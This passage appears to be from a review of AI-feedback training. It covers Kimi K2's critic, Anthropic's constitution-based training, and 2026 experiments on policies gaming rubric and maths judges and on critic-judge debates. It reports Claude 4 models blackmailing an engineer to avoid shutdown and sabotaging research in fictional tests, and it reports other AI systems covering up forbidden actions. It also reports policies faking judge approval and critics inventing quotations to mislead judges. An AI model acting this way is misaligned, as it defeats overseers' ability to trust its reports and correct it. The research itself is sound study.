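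Sharma and colleagues explain the success of human feedback in a similar way. People may not put much effort into writing thousands of example answers, but they can still recognise a better one. Language models have less trouble writing. Asking one to compare two long answers may even take more compute than asking it for a new answer, since it has to read both.

### How Moonshot anchors its critic

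Lambert describes how developers later extended AI feedback from preference labels to rubric-based rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with its model Kimi K2. Moonshot explains in its summary on the Kimi website that a computer can check results in mathematics and competitive programming, but usually can't check a research report.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained the model on both kinds of task. On checkable tasks, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct or the code passed its tests. On tasks such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers, then acted as the critic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It used three sets of rubrics. One described the values Moonshot wanted in its assistant, another was meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote the third for particular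 kinds of instruction. Some criteria could be compulsory, but the critic could weigh the others against its own judgement.

Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic, using a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to checkable tasks. If the critic ranks a failed program above one that passes its tests, the test results can correct it. These updates also help keep the critic current as the policy changes.

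Other work provides some support for this kind of anchor. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, true answers for only 1% of the prompts prevented a self-judging model from collapsing. But those answers corrected mistakes on the same kind of task, and it is less certain that better judgement on checkable tasks will carry over to subjective ones, as Moonshot expects. Learning which programs fail may not teach a critic to stop overrating confident or flattering prose. Moonshot's account of the method also doesn't compare the critic with one that received no updates.

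Moonshot clearly expected K2 to exploit weaknesses in its judges. Where an AI judge checked whether K2 had followed an instruction, the company added a separate check for false claims of compliance. It also trained a model to find factual claims unsupported by the text K2 was working from, and used that model's verdicts as a reward.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic has used versions of Constitutional AI to train Claude, its family of language models, since 2023. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data:

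- material that helps future models learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- answers that fit its values
- rankings of possible answers

The last two resemble the two stages of the 2022 method, since a model can imitate the answers and the rankings can supply a reward. Anthropic does not say how much of the training depends on each, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Claude's behaviour comes from AI rewards.

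### Does constitution-based training carry over to new situations?

A policy can earn high rewards on its training prompts and still behave badly elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers concluded that safety training had left a gap, because almost all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the models acted on their own and used tools.

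They tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, mostly by having it imitate them. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
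| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. Training on them worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with 28 times less text. The model trained on the advice examples also did best on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas had lowered misbehaviour on the tests without a comparable improvement in that assessment, so it could make a model look safer than it was.

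The last row shows the value of the critic. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer, reviewed it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that final step, the training hardly helped. Here AI feedback was used to improve text for imitation, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, so the result gives little information about how well the same judgements would work as a reward.

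Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Claude's RLHF training to select good examples of similar dilemmas. This worked even less well than a simple AI check that Claude had behaved properly, which had produced the 15% figure. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in such situations. If so, using its scores as a reward there would have been risky.

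The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the texts did not mention the tests. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models could end up with different values, so the documents affected what they learned from those examples.

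Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less encouraging about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

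The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples close to a test often fails to carry over, and that some other kinds of training work better. But they measured the improvement on a limited set of tests and accept that Claude might still behave badly in situations those tests do not cover. Lindsey gave an overall judgement and did not report an experiment that contradicts theirs.

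Neither account justifies relying on AI feedback under long optimisation. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. They think developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution and should monitor models closely during training.

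## How quickly and how far do models game an AI judge that sets their reward?

A policy can begin to game an AI judge within a few dozen training steps. In one experiment, the weakest judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, while the best still rejected about half of them. A better judge helps less when its rubric leaves out something important. These results come from experiments published in 2026, in which researchers trained a policy against a fixed judge and used a separate measure, such as known correct answers or a stronger judge, to check whether the policy was improving.

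### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used rubric rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. The judge that marked the criteria was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training.

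Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. If the policy had gained 20 points since the last check and all three members rejected 8 of them, the share would be 40%. Credit counted as genuine if even one panel member approved it, so the figures are probably too low.

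| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, most of the new credit it gave the policy was for things the policy's answers had not done. This would have been hard to predict from the judge's record before training. In medicine, only about 10% of its verdicts on the untrained model's answers were false acceptances.

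The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors. When the weak judge set the reward, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer addressed the right topic but missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, which is further evidence that AI judges tend to fail in the same ways.

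### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

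The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for containing a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training another policy on rebalanced rubrics.

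The stronger training judge still reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one. However, even a perfect judge cannot deduct points for faults that the criteria don't cover.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria, which doctors wrote to assess whether an answer gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained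 model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

When a rubric adds up separate criteria, easy points can make up for missing the one that matters. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

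Their remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose an easy criterion and a crucial one are worth 5 points each, and the policy meets the crucial one 10% of the time. If the criteria count separately, always meeting the easy one earns 5 points. If they form a group worth 10 points, always meeting the easy one earns only 1 point on average, because the answer meets both only 10% of the time. The policy then has much more to gain from learning the crucial one.

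Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone did not cause the loss. The full method also adds a sentence to each group describing a failure that cancels that group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with the full method scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, far below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up points therefore explains only part of the loss. Some of the rest may come from the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, and the added sentences are one way to fill such gaps.

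The harm also depends on the task. Two AI judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in dialogue and, almost always, in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time and the other about 1%. The judges disagreed so much in science that comparisons by AI judges without a rubric also need checking against human opinion.

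### Does the judge matter more, or the gap between judge and policy?

Kenton and colleagues hold that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If this gap matters most, a judge that works today will become unsafe as policies improve, but if the judge's own ability matters more, a good judge might stay useful for longer.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Each policy was trained against several fixed judges, making twelve combinations. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

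Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 unseen problems after 150 training steps.

| Judge | AUC before training | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
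| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger policy started at 61% and finished between 43% and 61%, depending on the judge. In all twelve combinations, average accuracy on unseen problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points at any check. The wrong solutions looked ordinary. The best judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

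The policies quickly learned to produce such solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false acceptance rate reached the midpoint between its starting value and 100% within about 20 steps, or roughly 1,300 answers. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy took about 90 steps, or nearly 6,000 answers, to reach that midpoint.

Wang also trained both policies with true correctness as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points on unseen problems, so its lack of progress in the main experiment was due to the judges. The smaller one improved by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat result under the best judge may reflect a short training run or limited ability. Neither explains its steep falls under the weaker judges, since its accuracy stayed about level when true correctness was the reward.

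A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed the problem, because accuracy on the training problems rose at first in eleven of the twelve combinations. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like the answer it was already most likely to give, and that this answer was correct no more often than before.

False acceptance eventually rose less for judges with a higher AUC (correlation −0.69). The rise's correlation with the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could have been zero. One comparison also counts against the gap explanation. The smaller policy faced a judge about six times its size, and the larger policy faced one about five times its size. If the gap determined how long a judge lasted, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but its false acceptance rate reached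 the halfway point 3.5 times sooner.

The experiment still cannot settle the question. With twelve combinations, the difference between the two correlations is within the margin of error. More importantly, Kenton and colleagues are concerned with judges weaker than the policy, and in eleven of Wang's combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy. The twelfth paired the larger policy with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, but that judge could solve almost as many of the problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%) and came from a different generation of models. Wang compared it with a judge that had already come to accept nearly everything, so a weaker judge could hardly do worse.

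Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge made gaming start sooner. This could be because a weaker judge is worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, or because it is further behind the policy. A clearer test would keep the judge fixed and train policies that range from weaker than the judge to much stronger.

Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge in medicine. For all three, the share of new credit that the panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies therefore did not game this judge noticeably more, but all three may have been more capable than the judge, or all three less capable.

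The two explanations also overlap. In Wang's data, all four judges that evaluated both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge's AUC, for instance, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. If better policies make mistakes that are harder to spot, a judge will become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as the policy improves, and developers would have to keep measuring how well it does so.

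### Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

Judges usually have several flaws, and a policy cannot exploit one until it happens to produce the right kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first flaw to be exploited from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

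Their runs used 256 answers per step. Suppose the untrained policy produces pattern A in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern A's exposure is then 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If pattern B appears in only 0.5% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.9, or about 1.2. The policy should therefore learn pattern A first, although someone who tested only the judge would think B was the greater danger.

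The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 patterns of worthless answer that some judges are known to accept. The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data in different amounts and measured how often each one then appeared. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began to exploit a pattern, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs.

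Six further runs used less planted data, with just two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six, and it also predicted roughly when this would happen. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy exploited another pattern instead, and exposure predicted which one in three of the four runs.

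The prediction applies only to the first flaw. Once pattern A appears in most of the policy's answers, the average reward is close to A's acceptance rate of 60%. Answers with pattern B then score well above average, so training begins to favour them. In three of four runs with this kind of pairing, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts. They ran twelve pairs of experiments that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The policy exploited a pattern in seven of the runs with hard problems and in none with easy ones. GRPO's relative scores explain much of the difference. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer receives a relative score of

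√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven. When the judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard prompt, that answer is often the only one accepted in its group, so it has a large effect on the policy.

The judge also has to accept a pattern more often than it accepts the policy's usual answers. At the start of these runs, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts and about 65% of answers to easy ones. Pattern A's 60% acceptance rate would be far above average on the hard prompts but slightly below average on the easy ones, where training would discourage it.

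A judge's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how easily a policy will exploit it. In one comparison of two related judges, the one with extra training in checking answers was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it also accepted some of the worthless patterns more often. The policy exploited this judge in all three runs with hard problems, and the other judge in only one.

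Exposure is useful for ranking flaws that developers already know about, but it cannot reveal unknown ones. The worthless answers in this study are also crude, and one newer judge the researchers tested accepted each of them at most 1.5% of the time. Fluent solutions with a single arithmetic error, like those that got past Wang's judges, are much harder to define and count in advance.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies subtler ways to game a judge, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format. The researchers deliberately made the reward flawed by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature of this kind, and they measured quality by the score without the bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between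 step 68 and step 478.

Gaming began latest for self-praise, whose odds of appearing in a good answer were only about half its odds of appearing in a bad one. Ordinary learning makes the features of good answers more common, so a habit that accompanies good answers can spread before the policy has gained much from the bonus itself. Measuring exposure before training would miss this growth.

The gaming also hurt the model's performance on HealthBench. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after it had learned to praise itself.

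### Is a stronger judge enough?

The Scale AI experiment and Wang's both support using a stronger judge, but they don't show that a judge's size or general accuracy reliably predicts how well it resists gaming. Wang compared three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family. False acceptance rose by 37% of the possible increase with the Qwen judge, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo.

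In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a policy trained on its own verdicts learned to write wrong answers that also fooled larger judges and judges from other families. A panel that required unanimous acceptance from three judges of different families accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help either.

Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. When the researcher told the judge to recompute the solution while checking it, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that works this way approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. False acceptance stayed at zero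 when this procedure supplied the reward during training.

The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. If it cannot, it will reject correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and the policy will learn little. The method also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, rather than essays or medical consultations, where two good responses can differ in almost every sentence.

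Cost is another obstacle. In the next experiment, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge for the same amount of text. The researchers could afford to use it for occasional checks but not for every answer in training.

### Changing the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a cheap judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so they remain comparable. This was meant to keep the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count.

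Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. In medicine, its score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores with and without dropout.

| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
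|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak score but did not stop it. In science, the policy with 50% dropout lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than ignoring none. Dropout hardly changed the best score in medicine and raised it slightly in science. Each setting had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

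The mathematics also suggests that dropout has a limited effect. On average, dropout shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the change. It therefore leaves the average incentive to exploit a criterion unchanged and mainly adds noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 5 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Training may therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than single tricks, though the researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is the cause.

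Rubric criteria often overlap, which makes randomly ignoring some of them less effective. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. Ignoring similar criteria together improved the results further in both subjects and at every model size. In medicine, giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most produced a lower late score (27.0%) than leaving the rubric unchanged.

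Another approach is to have an AI critic examine the rubric instead of the policy's answers, and to repair the rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that earns full marks under the rubric. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would pass. A second model call confirms that the fault is serious, and a third rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

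The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out an actual bad answer, the figure fell to 71.7%, probably because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers.

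Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about gaming, because the researchers tested finished policies and did not track true quality during training. The same model also attacked the rubrics, repaired them and judged whether each fault was real, so faults it cannot recognise will remain. Even a complete rubric would not prevent a training judge from misapplying it.

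### Stopping before the decline

If true quality rises and then falls, the training judge's score does not show developers the peak at which they could stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, this score was highest at or very near the end of training, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers without true answers cannot easily choose a stopping point.

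One solution is to check the policy occasionally with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs only the policy itself, not a judge. They had the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Early in training, the rubric makes a large difference to what the policy writes. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. When it stopped shrinking, the policy had usually stopped improving. In every run, the signal's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

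An AI agent can also look for gaming in the training logs. In the experiments with planted bonuses, the researchers gave an agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores, but not the size or nature of the bonus. The agent compared answers from different stages of training and identified the start of gaming to within about 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. However, each run had only one planted flaw, while real judges have many overlapping ones.

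Stopping training early helps little unless the model improves first. In Wang's experiment, accuracy on unseen problems barely rose before it levelled off or fell, so even at the best stopping point the model was hardly more accurate than the original policy.

The signal based on the policy's own probabilities can also miss problems that the rubric doesn't capture, because Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against the panel's rubric scores. Under the strong judge in medicine, the signal kept improving until the end of training, so a developer following it would not have stopped early. But when the panel models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers.

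## What happens when a critic advises an AI judge?

A critic can keep a policy from gaming a weaker AI judge, but a critic trained to win the judge's vote may itself start gaming the judge. Kenton and colleagues ran the closest test of whether advice protects a judge during training, in which they trained a policy against the same fixed judge with and without a critic.

### The experiment at Google DeepMind

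The policy was a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers knew the correct answers, but in the main runs they used them only to measure progress.

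When a critic took part, one model played both the solver and the critic, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The model could reason privately at length in both roles, but the judge saw only the final text. About half of each batch trained the model as a solver and half as a critic. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and longer ones lost reward.

The table compares these runs with runs that had no critic, and with a run in which the true answers supplied the reward.

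| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge advised by a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Before rounding, true answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and adding the critic raised accuracy by 2.11 points. The critic therefore recovered about 45% (2.11/4.67) of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge alone.

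That percentage is only a rough estimate. The researchers ran the true-answer version once, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.9%. If the true value were that low, the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic gave the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

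### Why stability matters more than the peak

Kenton and colleagues consider the modest 2-point gain less important than how accuracy changed afterwards. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy held steady from about 40% of the way through training. Developers who have no correct answers to check against cannot easily tell when to stop training, but if accuracy holds steady, they still get a good model when they stop late.

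The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

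Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, a judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 69 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, but its MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.29 because it now accepts 94 of the 100 solutions. In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic.

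Slower learning may explain part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters because training two roles together was harder to keep stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes would delay gaming even if the critiques were useless. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how the judge alone would have performed with slower learning. However, the solver also behaved differently when it faced a critic, and slower learning is a less natural explanation for that.

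Without a critic, the solver learned to include approval of its own work in its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary opponent. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answered 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed, so the correct answer is 704. The solver also wrote that the opponent "can't find flaws" and that the judge found the logic clean, and the judge accepted the solution.

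The judge's checking also became more superficial. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and it often just repeated the solver's steps.

Another result suggests why such habits spread. When the reward came from true answers, the policy received much more reward on its training problems than on unseen ones. The difference was smaller when the reward came from a judge, so learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas the mathematics differs from one problem to the next. A few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore teach the policy a habit that it uses everywhere.

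### What did the critic do?

With a critic, the solver did not develop the habit of impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one late example, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed a quantity could reach its lower limit. The critic pointed out that this was impossible, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer.

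The critic was not always honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference in the end, because it earned more reward by attacking. In one case, it claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the claim and dismissed it. At other times, the critic complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real, but this seldom won it a majority of the votes.

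In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so they accept a critic that lies as long as the solver learns to give better answers. This makes sense if the judge can reject the lies, but the same critic would be a poor adviser for someone who wanted a trustworthy review of the finished model's work.

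The reward also worked when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write convincing but incorrect solutions. The solver complied at first, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought it back to about its usual peak accuracy, with or without a critic, although the judge stayed more reliable with one. The researchers call this a mild test, and have not tried it on a model that learned to deceive during training.

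### When the critic games the judge

The limit on critique length was essential. In early runs without one, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what it can do. A limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

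The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. If the judge cannot check objections, the critic can make them up. To test this, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question. It put its accusations in bold or capital letters, and the judge often believed them.

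Letting the solver reply reduced the damage. The weakened judge's MCC held up best when it saw a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, less well without the rebuttal, and worst with the solution alone. With the rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate as it was under the normal judge with a critique. However, the rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations, so they did not make the exchange more honest. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

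In a concurrent experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic badly misled the judge. The policy was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and in the main runs the judge was a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion. The task was also mathematics, and the critic always spoke last. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without identifying a real error. In a version with four turns, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

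The solver's accuracy still rose throughout. To see how, suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions go unrewarded, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. This fits the earlier finding that wrongful rejections mainly slow learning. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

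The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one judge held up and the other did not. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's visible text to 150 words but let it reason privately first. They also used harder problems and more capable models. They note that the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems, and they think the team therefore limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic with little time to look for real errors may have had more to gain from rhetoric. The other team's published curves also come from a single random seed.

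### Does the critic need training?

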